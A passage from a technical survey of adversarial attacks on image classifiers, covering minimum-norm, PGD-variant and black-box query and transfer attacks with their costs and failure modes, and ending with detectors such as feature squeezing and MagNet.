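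On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, and each took about 1.1 seconds to compute instead of more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, they were about 25 times smaller than those of FGSM. The GoogLeNet comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, because it measures ℓ2 size while FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack, and because FGSM had to use one ε for all images.

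Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the true minimum. It also stops at the first crossing it finds, and it can't aim for a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, addressed both problems. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( largest z_i(x′) with i ≠ t, minus z_t(x′), −κ ).

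The z values are the logits, the raw class scores before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The term g is positive until the target class wins. The setting κ makes the attack continue until the target wins by a margin, and κ = 0 asks only for the label to change. The attack also has four further parts:

- It searches for the smallest c that works. If c is too small, the attack keeps δ small but never changes the label. If c is too large, it changes the label with an unnecessarily large δ.
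- It writes the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searches over v. The result is always between 0 and 1, so the attack doesn't need to clip it.
- It can start from several random points around the original image, no further away than the best adversarial example so far.
- It rounds the result to whole colour values. If rounding undoes the attack, it adjusts pixels one at a time until the label changes again.

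The rounding matters because the perturbations can be tiny. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed an ImageNet classifier's prediction by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven versions of g on MNIST. With random target classes, cross-entropy needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, while the difference of logits needed 3.47. Three versions based on probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44 to 55 per cent of the images. When a model is very confident, small changes in the image barely change its probabilities, so c has to be huge for the search to make progress. Closer to the boundary, the gradient grows quickly, and with the same c, the g term then far outweighs the size of δ.

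### Faster minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FAB and FMN

The search for c made the Carlini-Wagner attack require a lot of computation. In the comparison of losses, the attack ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so no single value would suit every image.

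Their attack, DDN, has no c. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It takes a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the current image is adversarial, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, where γ is a small number. Otherwise, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
3. It rescales the whole perturbation to have ℓ2 length ε and clips the image to the valid range.

DDN takes the direction of the perturbation from the gradient and adjusts its length, ε, according to the label the model predicts. Near the decision boundary, ε moves back and forth across it while slowly shrinking. Rony and colleagues used DDN to attack 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini-Wagner, and DDN also did better in untargeted attacks.

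DDN works only for ℓ2. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as locally flat, but it continues after the first crossing, moving along the boundary towards the point nearest to the original image. Each iteration solves a small optimisation problem, and the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which is manageable with CIFAR-10's 10 classes but not with ImageNet's 1,000. A targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one other class, and repeats the search for a few likely classes. A defence that adds randomness to the model can easily undo FAB's results because they are on or very near the boundary.

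The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) keeps DDN's cheap iterations and extends them to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, use the loss

L(x) = z_y(x) − (the largest other logit),

which is negative once the model gets the image wrong. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε by a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary:

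ε = ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖*.

The star means the dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient for an ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack. In the three-input example, the formula directly gives 0.5/3.5 = 0.143 for ℓ∞ and 0.5/2.291 = 0.218 for ℓ2. DDN starts at ε = 1, so with γ = 0.05 it would need about 30 iterations to shrink ε to 0.218.

After its first success, FMN raises and lowers ε as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller amounts. FMN also reduces the perturbation only when its norm exceeds ε, while DDN always rescales it to exactly ε. Constant rescaling is a problem for norms such as ℓ0, where the attack must find which few pixels to change.

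In Pintor and colleagues' own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN generally found smaller perturbations than the other attacks tested for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and found them faster. For ℓ2, the results were about equal. Pintor and colleagues describe FMN as robust to the choice of settings, but later work still found settings to tune. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes the loss, the step-size schedule and the gradient update interchangeable, and *HO-FMN* (2024) starts with no limit on ε.

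### Auto-PGD: step size and loss

PGD was still the usual test for a fixed budget, and it needs a step size. In the one-pixel example, a fixed step of 0.08 moves d from 0 to 0.08, where the gradient reverses, and then back to 0. PGD would repeat these two steps forever, and because the score is 0.15 at both points, more iterations would not improve it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two things for many of PGD's failures, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD deals with the step size. It first computes an ordinary PGD step, u, and then adds momentum, a share of the previous move:

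x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + 0.75(u − x(t)) + 0.25(x(t) − x(t−1)) ).

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole budget. With 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. In the one-pixel example, halving the step from 0.08 to 0.04 would put the next step, ignoring momentum, exactly in the middle of the adversarial region.

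The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and its gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1. Suppose a model with three classes has the logits 10, 7 and 4, so p is about 0.95. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any of the model's decisions, but p is now so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero and PGD doesn't move. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

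Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the logits 10, 7 and 4, this is −3/6 = −0.5. For 1,000, 700 and 400, it is −300/600, again −0.5, while the simple difference of logits goes from 3 to 300. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work on the three-input classifier above.

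The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Croce and Hein tested 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.84 per cent under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00 per cent under Auto-PGD, both with cross-entropy loss. It fell to 48.53 per cent when Auto-PGD used the DLR loss.

Averages hide the worst failures, however, so the next table shows robust accuracy separately for four CIFAR-10 models, from Mądry and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, Atzmon and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues. All the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. The targeted version tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

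| Model | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98 | 64.42 | 48.96 | 37.29 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 44.50 | 41.16 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The untargeted DLR attack had five restarts and the cross-entropy attack had none, so the columns don't perfectly isolate the effect of the loss. But restarts are unlikely to explain a fall from 89 per cent to almost zero. On Mądry and colleagues' own model, the two losses give similar results, which fits their conjecture about PGD. On the other three models, the conjecture fails badly when the attack uses cross-entropy.

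Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD, FAB and a black-box attack into AutoAttack, now a standard test suite.

### Steps, restarts and starting points

If a PGD attack starts from the original image, its step size times its number of steps must be at least ε, or it can't reach the edge of the budget. The HEART tutorial broke this rule in its adversarial training. From a random start, the attack may have to cross the whole range, a distance of up to 2ε.

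Running PGD for more iterations often adds little. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, and very small steps did not give better results. An evaluation that uses 1,000 iterations of PGD may therefore be no stronger than one that uses 50. Auto-PGD makes better use of extra iterations because it spends longer exploring before it reduces its step size.

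The number of iterations is also a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that some attacks make two passes through the model per iteration, while others add restarts or an internal search for settings. They also note that many implementations return the last image they tried instead of the best one. DDN, for example, ends close to the decision boundary, so its last image may well not fool the model.

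Restarts can only lower robust accuracy, because an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. They help when a run got stuck because of an unlucky starting point, but much less when the gradient is zero almost everywhere or every run uses the same unsuitable loss. They also take a lot of computation. One model that Croce and Hein tested had a reported robust accuracy of 52.81 per cent, measured using a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 steps per image. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reached 52.85 per cent with 900 steps per image.

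FMN can start from an image of another class instead of near the original image. It then uses a ten-step binary search to find the boundary between the two images, and its remaining queries to reduce the distance to the original. This avoids a flat region around the original but requires a suitable second image.

### Why a failed attack proves little

For the linear classifier, FGSM computed the worst input within the budget, so if it failed, no adversarial example existed within that budget. On a deep network, failure means only that this search didn't find one with the chosen loss and settings.

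Defensive distillation is the classic example of a defence that later attacks defeated. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

Running more attacks doesn't necessarily fix this. Pintor and colleagues note that most published attacks are small variations of the same technique and tend to fail together. If PGD fails because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero, FGSM with the same loss will fail too, so listing both in a table adds little evidence.

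## Black-box and gray-box attacks: substitute models, scores and decision boundaries

FGSM, PGD and the other white-box attacks need the target model's gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient zero can stop several of them at once. Black-box attacks do not need it. A transfer attack uses the gradient of a different model, a score-based attack uses the target's confidence scores, and a decision-based attack uses only its labels. Black-box attacks are useful to people testing defences as well as to real attackers, because a defence that only hides gradients often fails against them.

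The two kinds of query attack start on opposite sides of the decision boundary, as Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain in *BlackboxBench*, a library of 59 black-box attacks. A score-based attack starts from the original image and changes it until the label flips. A decision-based attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, often one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it closer to the original. It doesn't start from the original because a small change there usually shifts the scores a little but leaves the label the same, so the label doesn't show which changes help.

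### Transfer attacks

The substitute model in a transfer attack has to do the same task as the target. For ImageNet's classes, the attacker can use a published network, but for an unusual task the attacker has to train one, preferably on similar data. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "no-box" for the case where the attacker cannot query the target at all while preparing the example.

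The linear classifier from the previous section shows why this can work. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and it gives the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.5. Suppose the attacker's substitute has the weights (1.5, −1.2, −0.3). FGSM on the substitute lowers the first value and raises the other two. On the target, the first two changes lower the score and the third raises it, so the score falls by ε(2 + 1 − 0.5) = 2.5ε. The attack needs ε = 0.2 to reach the boundary, compared with 0.143 for a white-box attack. The substitute's weights can be quite inaccurate as long as most of the signs are right, but each wrong sign increases the ε needed.

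Most improvements to transfer attacks try to avoid fitting the perturbation too closely to one substitute. The momentum method adds up gradients over the whole attack. Sharma (2021), in *Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses*, gives the update as

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇J(x(t), y) / ‖∇J(x(t), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1)) ).

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops one very large gradient from outweighing all the others, and μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. If the gradient for a colour value keeps switching between positive and negative, its contributions mostly cancel. This should help the attack work on the target if the switching comes from peculiarities of the substitute and the directions that persist are ones the two models share.

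Input diversity changes the image at random before each gradient computation, for example by resizing it slightly and padding the edges. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it can't depend on the exact position of a few pixels. Other methods replace the loss with one based on the substitute's intermediate features, which may be more similar across networks than the final outputs are.

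An ensemble attack averages the gradients of several substitutes. In the linear example, the first substitute has the wrong sign for the third weight. If two more substitutes each have a third weight of 0.6, the average is (−0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. This has the right sign, so if the other two signs stay the same, the attack again needs only ε = 0.143.

Sharma tested these ideas on four CIFAR-10 networks, using each in turn as the substitute for the others. The momentum attack left the targets with 87 to 91 per cent accuracy, and one-step FGSM reduced accuracy further in all 12 pairs. Averaging the gradients of three networks brought the fourth network's accuracy down to between 75 and 82 per cent, about 6 to 12 points lower than the best single substitute achieved with the same attack.

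These results are weak evidence against momentum. Sharma wrote new code for the momentum attack, so its settings may be at fault. The images also had a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. If the stated ε of 0.03 applies to the rescaled values, it is only about 2/255 on the usual scale, a quarter of the common budget. One network's accuracy under attack was slightly higher than its reported accuracy on clean images. Sharma also notes that an ensemble attack with momentum won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017.

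A minimum-norm attack that stops exactly at the substitute's boundary is a poor choice for transfer, because the target's boundary may be slightly further away. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended a large κ for transfer, so that the substitute misclassifies the image by a wide margin.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

There is no agreed explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues list several possibilities. The simplest is that models trained for the same task learn similar features, weights or decision boundaries. One study found that the weights of different ImageNet models are not similar. This counts against the explanation based on weights but not the one based on boundaries, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights without changing its predictions.

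Another explanation is that each model has many independent directions that lead to an adversarial example, which makes two models more likely to have some in common. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that adversarial examples on MNIST form a space of about 25 dimensions. A third explanation is that adversarial examples fill dense regions of the input space, so models with somewhat different boundaries can still misclassify the same examples.

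The explanations don't clearly predict which attack transfers best. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, and other work in which iterative attacks transferred well when their gradients were suitably guided. An attack can also become stronger against the substitute but transfer less well to the target. An attacker who can't query the target therefore has no reliable way to tell whether more iterations are helping.

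### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimisation", estimates the gradient by changing one input value at a time:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h,

where e_i changes only value i and f is the loss, computed from the scores. In the linear example, raising the first value by 0.01 gives a score of 0.52 and lowering it gives 0.48. The difference, 0.04, divided by 0.02 is 2, which is exactly the first weight. Six queries give all three weights.

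The same calculation needs far too many queries for a large image. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so one full gradient needs 536,406 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore update only 128 randomly chosen values at a time, which takes 256 queries. They minimise the Carlini-Wagner objective, but with log probabilities in place of the logits, which a black-box attacker can't see.

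The attack can also reduce the number of values it searches to 3,072 by optimising a 32 × 32 noise image and enlarging it to fit the picture. If the search stops making progress, the attack moves to 64 × 64 and concentrates on the regions where the noise has changed most. A small search space may contain no adversarial example. For a picture of a bagel, the targeted attack failed at 32 × 32, but it could still use the noise to choose which pixels to try at the higher resolution.

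ZOO changes pixel values by a step h of 0.0001, while neighbouring colour values in an ordinary image file are 0.0039 apart. Saving the altered image as such a file would remove most of these changes, so an attacker who can only upload ordinary files needs much larger steps.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once. Their method is a version of natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws random noise u_i, queries the model with the noise added and then subtracted, and averages over n such pairs:

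∇P(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i) ] · u_i.

Here P is the probability of the target class and σ is the size of the noise. Each pair of queries measures how much P changes along one random direction, and the average gives more weight to directions with a larger change.

Suppose the attacker tries two directions on the linear classifier, (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). The score changes at a rate of 0.5 along the first and 3.5 along the second. The average of 0.5 × (1, 1, −1) and 3.5 × (1, −1, 1) is (2, −1.5, 1.5). Not all the sizes are right, but all three signs match the true weights, and FGSM needs only the signs. The estimate took four queries instead of six.

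For Inception-v3, NES estimates each gradient from 50 queries, using 25 random directions for an image of 268,203 values. The estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of typically about 0.01 between them. But the errors differ from step to step and mostly cancel, while the small correct part accumulates. Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD to run targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. The attacks succeeded on 99.2 per cent of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 gradient steps.

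The paper on the NES attack describes it as using 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods such as ZOO. The scale is probably right, but the paper does not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises an ℓ2 distance and the NES attack has an ℓ∞ budget.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested attackers who receive less of the model's output. When the model returns only the top label and its score, the attack starts from an image of the target class, because the output for the original image would not include a score for that class. The attack then gradually reduces ε, the allowed distance from the original, while keeping the target class on top. When the model returns only labels, the attack replaces each missing score with the share of 50 slightly altered copies of the image that still get the target label.

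| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| all class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last two figures differ by a factor of about 54, which is close to the 50 queries that now replace each score. The label-only figures come from 100 images rather than 1,000.

Estimated gradients can fail for some of the same reasons as exact ones. If a defence makes the scores almost flat around the image, the differences between queries become too small to use. Randomness in the model adds noise that can hide these differences, as Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. In the *NATTACK* (2019) experiments, NES's performance varied between networks, probably because its estimates are unstable where a network's output isn't smooth.

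### Random search with the Square Attack

The Square Attack uses scores but never estimates a gradient. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, with every colour value moved up or down by ε.
2. It picks a random square and a random sign for each colour channel, and sets the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε accordingly.
3. It queries the model once. If the margin between the correct class and the strongest other class has shrunk, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes it.
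4. It repeats the last two steps, using smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

The perturbation always uses the full budget, so the attack only has to choose the signs of the changes. Squares work well against image classifiers because the classifiers' first layers typically combine neighbouring pixels, so changing a solid patch has more effect than changing the same number of scattered pixels.

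The Square Attack does not rely on small differences between nearby inputs, so it can work where gradients are zero or very noisy. It does need score changes to identify which squares help, so the search is unguided if most squares leave the model's scores exactly the same. Suya and colleagues measured an average of 2,317 queries for the attack. This is much lower than the NES figure, but the comparison needs care because Ilyas and colleagues required a specific target class.

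### The Boundary Attack's random walk

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, needs only labels. For an untargeted attack, it starts from an image of random noise that the model does not assign to the original class. For a targeted one, it starts from any picture the model assigns to the target class. It then repeats two moves:

1. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and checks the label.
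2. If the image is still adversarial, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It keeps the step only if the image remains adversarial.

When the nearby boundary is flat, about half the sideways steps should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for the current step size, so the attack shortens the sideways step. If half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The attack adjusts the inward step in a similar way and stops when that step is close to zero.

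The Boundary Attack performed surprisingly well for a random walk. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, its median perturbation was smaller than Carlini-Wagner's and slightly larger than DeepFool's. It also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, where FGSM failed, though it needed ℓ2 changes about 8 per cent larger than on undefended networks for MNIST and about 50 per cent larger for CIFAR-10.

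But each full run on ResNet-50 took about 1.2 million queries, compared with 32,000 passes for Carlini-Wagner and 44 for DeepFool. An attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, people could clearly recognise the image as a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

### HopSkipJump's cycle

The Boundary Attack discards failed steps, so it gains little information from them. HopSkipJump uses both failures and successes to estimate which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) describe its three-stage cycle in *HopSkipJumpAttack*.

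The attack runs a binary search between a misclassified image and the original. It queries the model at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the decision boundary, and repeats. It ends with an image just on the adversarial side of the boundary.

**Direction estimate.** Around this image, it tries B random directions u_b of length 1 and records φ_b = +1 if the model misclassifies the altered image and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is

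v = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b,

where φ̄ is the average of all the φ values. Subtracting it reduces the error that arises because the image is never exactly on the boundary.

The attack moves the image along v, further into the adversarial region. In iteration t, it first tries a step equal to the current distance to the original divided by √t, then halves the step until the result is adversarial. A new binary search then brings the image back to the boundary, ideally at a point closer to the original.

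Labels carry less information than scores, so the direction estimate needs many queries. At the boundary of the linear classifier, moving in either of the directions used for NES, (1, 1, −1) or (1, −1, 1), raises the score and gives φ = −1. Adding the two directions with equal weight and reversing the sign gives (−2, 0, 0). (The sum leaves out φ̄ because, with only two directions, including it would cancel everything.) The attacker learns to lower the first value but learns nothing about the other two. NES got all three signs from the same directions because it used the scores to weight the second direction seven times as heavily as the first.

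The attack uses 100 random directions in its first iteration, and the number grows with the square root of the iteration number. Later iterations need more accurate estimates because they can reduce the distance by less.

| Iteration t | Queries for this estimate (100 × √t) | Total for all estimates so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 615 |
| 9 | 300 | 1,931 |
| 16 | 400 | 4,447 |
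| 25 | 500 | 8,563 |

The other two stages use few queries. With the ℓ2 settings for a CIFAR-10 image, each binary search takes 18 queries, or about 470 over a run of 25 iterations, and each iteration needs at least one query to test the step. The whole run therefore takes a little over 9,000 queries, about 95 per cent of them for estimating directions. The total grows faster than the number of iterations, and 50 iterations would need about 23,900 queries for the estimates, nearly three times as many as 25 iterations need.

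Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two label-only attacks at fixed numbers of queries. These are median ℓ2 distances, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Model and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
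| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In the untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump's advantage is largest at 5,000 queries, where its median distance is less than a tenth of the Boundary Attack's. In the targeted attack, its advantage is still growing at 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, about 70 per cent of HopSkipJump's untargeted ℓ∞ examples were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. Targeted attacks are still difficult on ImageNet, where a distance of 38.79 corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255 in every colour value.

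HopSkipJump can succeed even when a defence hides the model's gradients. On a distilled MNIST network, it succeeded on 86 per cent of images with 1,000 queries and an ε of 0.3. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it succeeded on 11.0 per cent with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4 per cent for the basic iterative method, a white-box attack that takes repeated steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright therefore recommend HopSkipJump as a first check on a new defence.

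Randomness near the boundary interferes with the binary search, which may get different labels for the same image. Against a defence that took a majority vote over random copies of the input, the researchers had to use a coarser search. They also suggest that a model could resist label-only attacks by adding an "unknown" class for uncertain inputs or by limiting queries near the boundary. A detector that monitors sequences of queries could also easily flag thousands of nearly identical images.

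HopSkipJump's small steps are even harder to store in an ordinary image file than ZOO's. For a CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ2 distance of 1, each random direction changes a typical colour value by about 0.000006, over 600 times less than the gap between neighbouring values in such a file. The published query counts assume that the model accepts exact decimal inputs.

*ADBA* (2024) describes a later label-only attack that compares two directions at a single approximate distance to see which one already changes the label, without finding the boundary precisely. The paper reports that the attack clearly outperformed four earlier ones on six ImageNet models.

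### Attacks that combine queries and substitutes

An attacker can train a substitute model on labels obtained from the target. Brendel and colleagues describe a method by Papernot and colleagues in which the attacker creates artificial images during training and queries the target for their labels. Attacking more images afterwards requires no further queries. The method worked on MNIST, where images of the same digit look much alike, but as of 2017 nobody had shown that it could work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A substitute for a more varied task has to copy a much more complicated decision boundary, so it needs many more labels.

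A substitute can also provide the starting point for a query attack. If an example transferred from the substitute fools the target, a decision-based attack can start from it instead of from random noise and reduce the perturbation further. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, an example with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 is at most 24.3 from the original in ℓ2, so a targeted example that transferred at this budget would be closer to the original than HopSkipJump's median after 5,000 queries.

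Targeted examples transfer much less often than untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite an ensemble attack on a commercial classifier in which only 18 per cent of targeted examples transferred. If an example doesn't transfer, a score-based attack can still start from it, because it may already be near the target model's decision boundary. Suya and colleagues reduced the Square Attack's average to 117 queries by trying transfer first.

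The Biased Boundary Attack uses the substitute throughout the search. It mixes the substitute's gradient and smooth, low-frequency noise into its random steps, so more of them go in useful directions. It still uses the target's labels to choose which steps to keep, so a poor substitute mainly wastes queries, whereas it would make a pure transfer attack fail. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that score-based attacks that used a substitute were among the most query-efficient.

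In the last case, a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Sharma trained several copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting weights and tested adversarial examples from one copy on another. The copies had about 85 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Accuracy when the attacker has the weights | Accuracy when the attacker has only the architecture |
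|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.16% | 76.70% |
| Momentum | 31.03% | 81.77% |
| PGD | 26.62% | 73.72% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 29.17% | 81.97% |

The best attack without the weights reduced accuracy by only about 11 points. Knowing the architecture does not seem to have helped. In Sharma's other experiments, PGD examples from three different architectures reduced a ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.6 per cent to between 69 and 78 per cent. The comparison is rough because the networks came from separate training runs and the budget was probably very small. It still suggests that an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights can be weak.

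### What each attack needs, costs and fails on

| Attack | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | a substitute for the same task | no queries while preparing the example, but possibly a model to train | the substitute's boundary differs from the target's; the defender trained on transferred examples |
| Substitute trained on the target's answers | labels for many inputs | queries for training, then none per image | the task is too varied for the substitute to copy |
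| ZOO | all class scores | 2 queries per value, or 536,406 for one full Inception-v3 gradient | flat or random scores; rounding of inputs |
| NES | scores | median of 11,550 queries (targeted, ImageNet) | flat, random or uneven scores |
| Square Attack | scores | average of 2,317 queries in Suya and colleagues' test | scores that don't show which changes help |
| Boundary Attack | labels and a misclassified starting image | about 1.2 million queries for a full run on ResNet-50 | too few queries |
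| HopSkipJump | labels and a misclassified starting image | a little over 9,000 queries for 25 iterations on CIFAR-10 | random labels near the boundary; rounding of inputs; limits on similar queries |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | substitutes and scores | average of 117 queries with four substitutes | a poor substitute removes most of the saving |

These query counts can't be used to rank the attacks because each has a different stopping point. The NES figure is the number of queries needed to reach a chosen class within a fixed ε. The Boundary Attack figure is the number needed to shrink the perturbation until it stops improving, and the HopSkipJump figure is the number used in 25 iterations, whether or not the result is good enough.

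For someone testing a defence, the last column is at least as useful as the costs. A zero gradient defeats PGD but not HopSkipJump. Random labels near the boundary can mislead HopSkipJump but don't affect how an attacker computes a transfer attack, so running an attack of each kind is worthwhile.

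## Detecting adversarial inputs and hardening the model

Every attack described so far produces an altered image that the model gets wrong. A defender can try to recognise and reject such images, or can change the model so that it classifies them correctly.

Detectors are all based on the assumption that an adversarial image differs from ordinary images in some way that people can't see but a program can measure. They differ in what they measure.

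### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing measures how much the model's prediction changes when the image becomes simpler. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that this detail gives the attacker room to work. Their "squeezers" reduce the number of levels per colour, replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or average similar patches of the image. The suspicion score is

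s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁,

where g(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. The score is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if the model is completely sure of a different class each time.

Suppose a three-class model gives an image the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and its squeezed version (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The score is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. A clean image might go from (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) to (0.06, 0.88, 0.06), with a score of 0.14. The best CIFAR-10 detector had a threshold of 1.14, so it would flag the first image and accept the second.

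That detector runs three squeezers and takes the largest score, because each squeezer removes a different kind of perturbation. On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white removes a change of 0.3 from any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. But it can't undo an ℓ0 attack that turns a few pixels from black to white. The median filter works better against that attack because it usually removes isolated white pixels.

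Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5 per cent of them exceeded it. The detectors caught 98 per cent of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 86 per cent on ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98 per cent of the examples from each Carlini-Wagner attack but only 21 per cent of those from FGSM, a much weaker attack. This is probably because light smoothing easily undoes Carlini-Wagner's very small perturbations, while FGSM changes every value by the full ε. All these attacks were oblivious, meaning that they did not take the detector into account.

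### MagNet

MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then tries to reproduce it. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, train it only on clean images, so it should reproduce similar images well and others less well. The reconstruction error,

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖,

is the suspicion score. A very small perturbation barely changes this error. For CIFAR-10, MagNet therefore also compares the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x), which is much like feature squeezing with an autoencoder as the squeezer. If an image passes the detectors, the classifier receives a reconstruction of it instead of the original. This step, the "reformer", is meant to repair perturbations that were too small to detect.

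On CIFAR-10, MagNet either flagged or correctly classified 93.7 per cent of Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 examples, all of which had fooled the undefended classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent. The detectors were better at catching examples with a large κ, which needs larger perturbations, and the reformer was better at repairing those with a small κ. Performance was lowest at intermediate values of κ but stayed above 80 per cent.

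Meng and Chen call this a black-box test, although their attacker knows everything about the classifier and lacks only the defence's parameters. When they removed the detectors and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the classifier and reformer together, accuracy fell to zero. They then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random as the reformer, which brought accuracy back to about 81 per cent.

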